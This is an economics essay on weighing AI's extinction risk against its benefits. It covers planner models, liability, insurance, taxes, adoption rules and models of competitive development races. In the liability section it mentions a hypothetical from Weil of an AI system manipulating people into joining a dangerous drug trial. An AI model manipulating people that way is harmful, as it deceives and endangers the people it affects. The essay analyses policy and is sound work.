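In the simplest version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Comparing the two requires a value for a year of life. Jones started from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The planner should keep using AI as long as

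*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and *g* is the growth that AI brings. With a 1 per cent risk, another year costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and gains 10 per cent, so it is worth having. With a 2 per cent risk the cost is 12 per cent, and the planner should never start.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and get less out of an extra dollar. At a 1 per cent risk the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Jones used

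*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*)

Here *c* is consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *ū* sets the value of being alive, with death counted as zero. When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes ln *c*. If *c* is 1 for today's average American, the value of life given above makes the formula 6 + ln *c* when *γ* is 1 and 7 − 1/*c* when *γ* is 2.

| Consumption, compared with today's American average | Well-being, logarithmic | Well-being, *γ* = 2 |
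|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

With logarithmic utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. When *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. When *γ* is 3, the total risk is only 2 per cent.

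Jones said that the yearly risks were "completely made up". The planner's choice also depends on the value of life. In a later paper, Jones put average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. At that value, and with logarithmic utility, the planner facing a 2 per cent yearly risk would use AI for five years and accept a total risk of almost 10 per cent, instead of refusing to start.

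### Higher incomes and longer lives

In the second version the planner takes the whole risk at once and, if people survive, growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones also considered a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and the possibility that AI would cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

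| What AI brings | Almost logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, infinite wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise never get richer, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent. The figure in the table is half that because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain.

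That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Someone who lives twice as long has twice as many good years, whereas a hundred times the income makes each year only slightly better. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. By Jones's formula, with *γ* at 2, this would justify a risk of about 26 per cent even if AI added nothing to growth. Infinite consumption without longer lives would justify only 7 per cent.

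A planner who expects AI to cure diseases should therefore accept far more risk than one who expects it to make people rich. Estimates of AI's economic value in the trillions and quadrillions of dollars are a poor guide to acceptable risk, because beyond a certain point more money hardly changes how much risk is acceptable. According to Stanford GSB Insights' *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024), Jones cautioned that none of his results were predictions or recommendations.

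### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planner can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will build AI and estimates how much society should spend to reduce the danger. Its benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output, mostly by limiting their activities, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

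His main case assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. A life is valued at $10 million, *γ* is 2, and future generations are given no weight. On these assumptions, the March 2025 draft puts optimal spending at 15.8 per cent of output a year for ten years. For the United States that is about $4.7 trillion a year, and it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

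When Jones changed one assumption at a time, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk ranged from 5.9 per cent of output, if money could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if the planner also cared about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

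The main result looks too high on Jones's own figures. A year's output is about $85,000 per person. Spending all of it would lower everyone's chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The draft seems to count the sacrifice once, although people would make it in each of the ten years. With all ten years counted, the same equation gives spending of zero in the main case, about 5 per cent of output a year if the planner cares about one future generation, and about 8 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

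Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so 5 per cent is not an extreme assumption. The case for very large spending is strong for anyone who accepts those estimates, but purely selfish people who put the risk at 1 per cent would need a cheaper way to reduce it than Jones's main case assumes.

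### Why a company would accept more risk

A company compares its own gain with its own loss, and both can be very different from society's. Suppose a developer would earn $1 trillion if its system worked, and the world, including the developer, would gain $10 trillion. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system instead kills 10 million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $100 trillion, but the developer could lose only the $100 billion of assets it owns.

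| | Developer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the system works | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $0.1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected result at a 10% risk | $0.89 trillion gain | $1 trillion loss |
| Highest acceptable risk | 91% | 9% |

The highest acceptable risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the catastrophe would kill 20 million people instead of 10 million, society's expected loss rises to $11 trillion, but the developer's calculation doesn't change.

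The difference comes partly from limited liability. When a company cannot pay its debts, creditors and victims can claim what the company owns but usually not its shareholders' homes or savings. This protection lets people invest in businesses they don't run. It also means that once a possible accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, the owners have no financial reason to care whether it could be even larger.

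The legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986), in *The judgment proof problem*, explained why such companies also buy too little insurance. Suppose someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. Without insurance, that person can lose only $30,000. With full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 that the person would never have had to pay, so even a cautious person may decide not to buy it.

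AI developers are rich, but their wealth is small compared with the possible harm. The $131 billion that Anthropic held before its share sale would compensate for about 13,000 deaths at $10 million each.

However, limited liability covers only financial losses, and founders and shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else. A selfish founder who is already very rich should be among the least willing to take that risk. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes 1,000 times the American average has a well-being of 6.999 out of a possible 7, and should accept at most about a one in 7,000 chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. The profit motive therefore does much more to explain why a company might risk other people's lives than why a rich founder who took the danger seriously would risk everyone's, including their own.

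Concern for humanity may be the better explanation. In Jones's model with *γ* at 2, a founder who expects AI to halve everyone's death rate could accept a risk of up to 29 per cent, and would go ahead at 10 per cent even without earning anything. A founder who cared just as much about other people but expected AI only to raise incomes would accept no more than 4.9 per cent. Giving the project to a charity or a government would remove the profit motive but might not make the builder more careful.

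The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of the leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They have continued to build it. This suggests that acknowledging the danger is not enough to make them stop, though we can't tell from it what level of risk would be.

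### Future generations

The simplest objection to Jones's thresholds is that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. His planner counts these people but discounts the future. With *γ* at 2, the highest acceptable risk in return for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when Jones put more weight on the future. Without discounting, it would fall to zero.

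But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. With very little discounting, the future with AI becomes about eleven times as valuable as the future without it, so the planner would accept a ten-in-eleven chance of losing everything.

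A good reason to distrust the comparison is that the model assumes people who reject AI never reduce their death rate by any other means and never get a second chance to build it. If they could build a safer system 50 years later, they would lose only 50 years of benefits by rejecting the present one, not the whole difference between the two futures.

Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each gives an individual the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. They should accept less risk than the table shows.

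### Consent

Most of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it, and they would differ in how much they would accept. With *γ* at 2, and leaving out ordinary growth, an average American should accept up to a 14 per cent chance of death in return for unlimited consumption. Someone with half the average American's current consumption should accept up to 29 per cent, and someone with twice as much only 7 per cent. If the project went ahead at a risk of 10 per cent, the richest of the three would be taking the gamble against their will.

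Defenders of the planner can reply that governments impose risks without unanimous agreement whenever they license a power station or a road, and that a refusal to build also affects people who never agreed to it. A sick person who would have accepted the gamble loses the chance of a cure. This is a reasonable defence of a decision by an accountable government, especially one that has consulted other countries, but a weaker defence of a decision by a private company. A poor person's willingness to take the gamble depends on receiving the benefits, and Jones's model assumes that everyone shares in them.

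### Guesswork

Nobody can measure the chance that a new kind of machine will kill everyone. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, stressed the huge uncertainty about the inputs. But he praised the attempt and argued that economists should not abandon important problems just because they lack data.

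A decision-maker has to act on some estimate, even if it is only implicit. The thresholds show which disagreements between estimates matter. People who put the danger at 2 per cent and at 10 per cent can agree to go ahead if the highest acceptable risk is 29 per cent, but not if it is 4.9 per cent. AI researchers' estimates lie on both sides of that lower threshold, so someone who expects higher incomes but not longer lives gets no clear answer from the model, but does have a strong reason to find out more before building.

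### The cost of delay

If AI could halve an annual death rate of 1 per cent in a world of 8 billion people, each year of delay would mean 40 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Supporters of rapid development therefore argue that caution is not automatically the safe choice.

Jones's model can compare building AI now with waiting. Suppose that *γ* is 2, AI would halve the death rate and bring 10 per cent growth, and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent. Building now is then better than never building, but waiting a year is better still if it would reduce the risk to about 9.5 per cent. If AI would raise growth without lowering the death rate, and the risk were 3 per cent, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by just 0.14 percentage points.

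The benefits lost to delay are a strong argument against a pause unless it makes the system noticeably safer, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and in the new results a pause was worthwhile under some of his assumptions.

### Making developers liable

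A government could bring a company's threshold closer to society's by making the company pay for the harm it causes. Weil argues that American law currently does little to make companies pay. Under negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take an established precaution. If the developer ran all the standard tests before release and a criminal then used the model for an enormous fraud, the developer would probably owe nothing.

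Weil prefers strict liability, which already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. The same rule would give developers a reason to look for better precautions than the standard ones, or to delay a release when no precaution was good enough.

Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. One of his examples is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The developer would pay for the injuries and also for risking a far larger disaster.

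The size of the charge depends on how often such near misses happen. If there were 1,000 for each catastrophe that caused $100 trillion of harm, a court could charge $100 billion for each near miss, which the developer in the example could barely afford. If there were only ten, the charge would have to be $10 trillion, and the developer would again go bankrupt long before paying it all.

In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged that the threat of damages might lead companies to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. Developers might move abroad, and governments are largely immune from such lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators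 take over. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

Full liability could also stop projects that would benefit society. Weil answers that developers, and customers who pay higher prices, will carry on whenever the benefits exceed the risks. That would be true if the developer collected most of the benefits, but innovators have usually kept only a small share. If the risk of catastrophe in the example above is 5 per cent, society can expect to gain $4.5 trillion. But a developer that earned $1 trillion from success and had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose about $4 trillion, so it wouldn't build. For the developer to make the right decision, a government would have to reward it for the benefits it gives to others as well as charge it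 for the harm.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a powerful model. An insurer could then pay at least part of any damages, and the developer would pay for the risk in advance through its premiums. Weil now proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk in February 2026.

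*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that requiring companies to carry liability insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can see what precautions they take, because an insurer can then charge a careless company more. If insurers cannot see the precautions, the requirement can make companies less careful, because a company pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer has its own assets at stake. AI developers would therefore have to give insurers reliable ways of testing how dangerous a model is, and those tests are still at an early stage. The requirement can also exclude small companies that would have done more good than harm.

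At a 10 per cent risk, insurance for $1 trillion of harm would cost at least $100 billion, but the developer in the example expects to gain $890 billion, so it would still go ahead. It would stop only if it had to bear about $9 trillion of harm, and no insurance market could provide that much cover.

Governments have sometimes dealt with this problem by capping liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped it for American nuclear power stations, which helps operators get insurance and victims get compensation. Weil opposes a cap for AI because developers would then leave the worst outcomes out of their calculations. He also thinks that capped liability and detailed regulation together almost entirely stifled nuclear power, an unusually safe source of energy. Supporters of AI fear that it would be stifled too.

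### Taxes

A tax avoids the problem of bankruptcy because the government collects it before any disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how such a tax could work across an economy. In the model, companies in every sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some companies cannot switch back.

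The best tax for each sector is

chance of disaster in the coming year × chance that the sector cannot switch back × present value of the damage to others

In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors cannot switch back, so the first two terms multiply to 0.5 per cent. Suppose the yearly damage to other people would equal the value of the sector's output with the new technology. If the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, the present value of that damage is 71 times the sector's yearly output, and the tax starts at about 36 per cent of output. The companies using AI would pay the tax, but it would leave them less to spend on the developer's products.

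The tax rises as the technology becomes more powerful and falls as people become more confident that it is safe. Setting it correctly requires detailed knowledge of the harm each sector could do. A single rate for all sectors is easier to administer, but the companies with the least to lose would still adopt the technology first, even if they could do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy.

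Jones suggested a simpler option, a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. The revenue could be useful even if the rate was wrong. But a chip used for medical research would be taxed the same as one used to train a dangerous model, so the tax would reduce computing more reliably than it reduced risk.

### Slower adoption

A government could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. Acemoglu and Lensman showed that, in their model, some rule of this kind always does better than no regulation if companies don't bear the full cost of a disaster.

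Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. In the numerical example, the chance that it is harmful falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3 per cent after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest, and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

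A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its power. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year has a present value of 500 times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6 per cent. The benefits are larger too, but most come so far in the future that a short delay loses little. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

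A rule like this could deter a developer more than the price of its chips does. If the developer had to wait 20 years to sell to a sector, those sales would be worth 85 per cent less today at a 10 per cent discount rate.

The strongest argument against waiting is that people may learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it. Joshua Gans (2024) assumed this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and under that assumption faster adoption can be better. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people find out as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology.

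Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 per cent chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each. Ignoring discounting, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But if people can see the damage and stop, the second period has an expected gain of 0.7, so it is worth adopting AI to find out whether it is harmful. If they cannot stop, the second period also has an expected loss of 0.2, and full adoption is a mistake. Gans found that a limited trial can still be worthwhile in such cases if the danger is not too great.

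Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to avoid harm, and that their results depend on numbers nobody knows well. Gans's argument is convincing for harms such as fraud or lost jobs, which people can observe and often reverse. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would survive to use the lesson. But slower adoption, such as keeping a system out of hospitals and banks, would not prevent extinction if the catastrophe began while the developer was still training the system or using it internally.

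## How competition changes the decision to build

A company without rivals can keep an unprofitable or dangerous system from existing by not building it. If the company has rivals, one of them may build the system anyway. Competition can therefore lead a company to accept costs or risks that it would refuse if it were alone.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to try to build transformative AI. Success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 60. If both try, each has an even chance of winning. If only one tries, the other loses existing customers worth 30.

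| | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Company enters | 40 | −10 |
| Company stays out | 0 | −30 |

Each company does better by entering, whatever its rival does. It earns 40 instead of 0 if the rival stays out, and loses 10 instead of 30 if the rival enters. Both therefore enter and expect to lose 10 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had stayed out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

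The example overstates the case for entering a little, because a company that enters and loses the race might also lose its old customers. An even chance of losing that 30 lowers its expected result from −10 to −25, which is still slightly better than −30.

Without the threat to existing business, a company whose rival enters would lose 10 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it would stay out. The high cost would deter the second entrant but not the first, which expects to gain 40. If neither company knows what the other will do, each might enter with a probability of 80 per cent, at which the other can expect the same return from entering as from staying out. Both would then enter 64 per cent of the time, and the prize would go unclaimed only 4 per cent of the time.

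In general, if the prize is *V*, the cost is *C* and the threatened loss is *L*, a company will enter against a rival when

*C* < *V* ÷ 2 + *L*

A company will enter alone when the cost, *C*, is less than *V*. With a threatened loss of 30, both companies enter if the cost is below 80, only one enters if it is between 80 and 100, and neither has a reason to go first if it is above 100. With no threatened loss, the second company enters only if the cost is below 50.

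When the threatened loss is very large, a company's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the cost is 110 and the loss is 70. A company that is sure its rival will stay out should stay out too, because it would lose 10 by entering. But if it expects the rival to enter, it should also enter and lose 60 instead of 70. Both companies might therefore stay out or both might enter, depending on what each believes about the other, and either outcome can last. A promise to stay out is worth keeping here if the other side can check it. In the original example, a promise would not be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it.

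### Why spending too little can look worse

The heads of two of the largest investors in AI have described investing too little or too late as the greater risk. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai told analysts that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. On Meta's call the same month, Mark Zuckerberg said he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than too late. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

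Both men run companies with a lot to lose. Alphabet earns much of its money from search, which a rival's AI assistant could replace. But Pichai also gave a reason unrelated to rivals, which was that Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in its business. If a company in the example could recover 20 of its 60 by reusing equipment, it would expect to gain 10 by entering against a rival, and there would be no dilemma. The two executives' statements fit the example, but they don't show that either company expects to lose money. Executives also have an obvious reason to tell shareholders that heavy spending is the cautious choice.

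Shareholders may add to the pressure from competitors. Stuart Russell believes that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*), but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no existing business to protect when they started, so the threat of losing customers can't explain why they entered the market. It may help explain why they stay, since they now have large revenues to lose if they fall behind and their customers can switch quickly.

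### What the theory of research races adds

Economists studied this kind of competition long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled identical firms racing for a single invention. Each firm pays once for research, and paying more raises its chance of finishing at any given moment. The first to finish takes the whole prize.

When more firms compete, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner. Suppose one firm working alone would succeed at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and so take ten years on average. If three firms compete and each cuts its spending so that its rate falls to 6 per cent, their combined rate is 18 per cent and the average wait is about five and a half years.

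Loury identified two kinds of waste. Each firm ignores how its research lowers the other firms' chances, so it spends more than the firms would choose together. Too many firms also enter, because they keep joining as long as they expect a profit. If firms have equal chances at a prize of 100 and no other costs, an entry cost of 20 attracts five of them, who together spend the full 100. An entry cost of 30 attracts three and leaves a combined gain of 10, while a cost of 60 attracts only one and leaves 40. A higher entry cost can therefore reduce waste, though the invention would probably come later.

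Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research speeds up innovation. They concluded that competing firms may do research faster than is best for society and with too little risk, meaning the risk that a line of research fails, not danger to the public. For example, developers in a race might all scale up a method that works when society would benefit if some of them looked for a better one.

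An established company may also pay to build transformative AI before a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but would earn 35 if it shared the market with one rival, who would also earn 35. The monopolist would pay up to 65 to win the race, and the newcomer only up to 35. For the same reason, a hyperscaler could outbid a start-up even when the start-up has better ideas.

The waste in Loury's model doesn't show that society already spends too much on AI research. That waste appears even when the winner collects everything the invention is worth to society, but Nordhaus found that innovators usually keep about 2 per cent of that value, which leads to too little research. A race can correct some of that shortfall when the invention is harmless, but if the invention might cause a catastrophe, more speed can do damage that competitors don't have to compensate anyone for.

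### When somebody else would build it anyway

Jones's thresholds for acceptable risk apply to a planner who can choose whether the machine exists, which a company with rivals often can't do. Suppose the two companies in the first example would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the first machine carries a 10 per cent risk no matter who builds it. If its rival enters, a company loses 30 plus an expected 100 from catastrophe by staying out, and 10 plus the same 100 by entering. The risk is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, even if it is far above the level that either company would accept on its own.

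A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to enter the race, and that reason is stronger the more the company cares about avoiding catastrophe. If its own machine would carry a 5 per cent risk and its rival's 10 per cent, and each is equally likely to win, its entry lowers the average risk from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

That argument depends on how the rival responds. If the new competition makes the rival hurry, and the risk from its machine rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the average risk returns to 10 per cent and the benefit disappears. Every developer may also believe that it is the careful one, in which case some of them are wrong.

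### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects the care that competitors take. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

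A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The winner of a successful race gets 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

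*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers *s*, because each team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of at most 0.3. If the leader took any more care, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

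These formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a weak team learns that it can win only by taking risks, or a leader learns that somebody is close behind. Teams take more care when they are less hostile to each other. With five teams, halving the enmity reduces the danger to 20, 44 and 45 per cent.

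Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Under those conditions only the weakest teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The model can't show whether cost deters builders, because it assumes that entry is free and the number of teams is fixed. It also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. An enmity of 1, which means a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, is hard to believe if the disaster is extinction, since a founder who loses the race is still alive. It is more believable for a company that would go bankrupt either way. Limited liability makes defeat and disaster look alike on the company's accounts, which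 is a reason to expect companies to behave more like the hostile teams than their founders' own interests would suggest.

### Watching each other

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on teams being unable to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

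Both companies race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing doesn't last and they pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels either pattern can last, much as in the two-company example with a very large threatened loss.

For instance, suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 4 per cent a year, and that safety research can keep up with half that speed. Pacing would then lower their profit growth by 2 percentage points a year. They would do better by pacing together if racing carried a yearly disaster risk equivalent to more than 2 per cent, but each might still race if it expected the other to. The companies in the model also count only their own profits, so they could choose to race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable.

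Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a time, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Openness about what companies are doing therefore helps when they can respond to each other, but information about who is ahead can hurt when they can't. Today's industry seems closer to the first situation, since developers release models every few months and can speed up or slow down between releases.

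Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of racing during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that is better than human scientists in every field. In his illustrative example, three racing developers put half of their computing into making models more capable and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

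The difference comes from how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent a month, which equals the discount rate. With three racing developers, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75 per cent. Arriving earlier also improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that reduces the danger by less than about 8.3 per cent a month.

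These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger at full speed were 25 per cent instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half of their computing to capability research, so the model can't independently show that competition drives them. The rule itself is extreme, since developers would put only 0.06 per cent of their computing into capability research. If it could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the danger would fall from 75 to 47 per cent.

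### Whether high cost helps by leaving fewer racers

A high price rules out most potential builders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Very few of these programmes could pay for a training run costing billions of dollars.

A high cost limits how many groups can build transformative AI, which matters if the least cautious group decides the outcome. Suppose the AI is too dangerous to build, but each group that can afford it has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. With three such groups, the chance that at least one builds it is 27 per cent. With ten it is 65 per cent, and with 72 it is almost certain. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

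In Gan's model, the number of developers also affects how hard each of them races.

| Developers | Share of computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The table assumes that extra developers don't add to the danger at a given speed. If each developer does add danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan tried.

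Members of a small group can also monitor each other more easily. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, whereas ten form 45. Large projects are harder to hide, because a gigawatt data centre needs a grid connection and a very large building. Outsiders can see the site, although they can't easily tell what its chips are computing.

However, a high price keeps out builders who lack money, whether or not they are cautious. Those who remain may be the ones with the most to lose by falling behind, and two bitter rivals can be more dangerous than three less hostile ones. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with *μ* at 2 and every team knowing everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent for two teams with an enmity of 1 and 32 per cent for three teams with an enmity of 0.5.

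High cost also makes it expensive to stop. Anthropic, for example, must pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if the computing goes unused. This is less of a problem while chips are scarce, because a developer that pauses training can use its chips to serve customers. If demand weakened, a developer that paused would be paying for idle chips.

The cost barrier is also temporary. At the rate costs have been falling, a builder with a tenth of the necessary budget can afford the same system about 18 months later, and open models have trailed the leaders by even less. An agreement among the few builders who can afford frontier systems today would soon have to include new members or keep them out by law.

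According to Fudenberg and Koh, some critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies that meet to limit research could also limit output or fix prices. Gan thinks competition authorities could treat rules on research speed and safety separately from agreements about prices, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

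If only one company holds back, the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. In Gan's model, if one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring.

Gan also found that if all developers published their findings immediately, they would slow down as much as under the common rule, because none could get ahead and so none would have a commercial reason to hurry. In practice, open releases come late and leave some research private, so developers would still have some reason to race. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign competitors.

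### Rivalry between states

Governments increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Commentators often call the competition between the United States and China an arms race. Bove recalled Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

A state that believes this has much more to lose by staying out than a company does. In the two-company example, raising the threatened loss from 30 to 500 would make entering against a rival worthwhile at any cost below 550, even though the prize is only 100. The expected return then has very little effect on the decision, and the remaining financial limit is how much money the state can raise.

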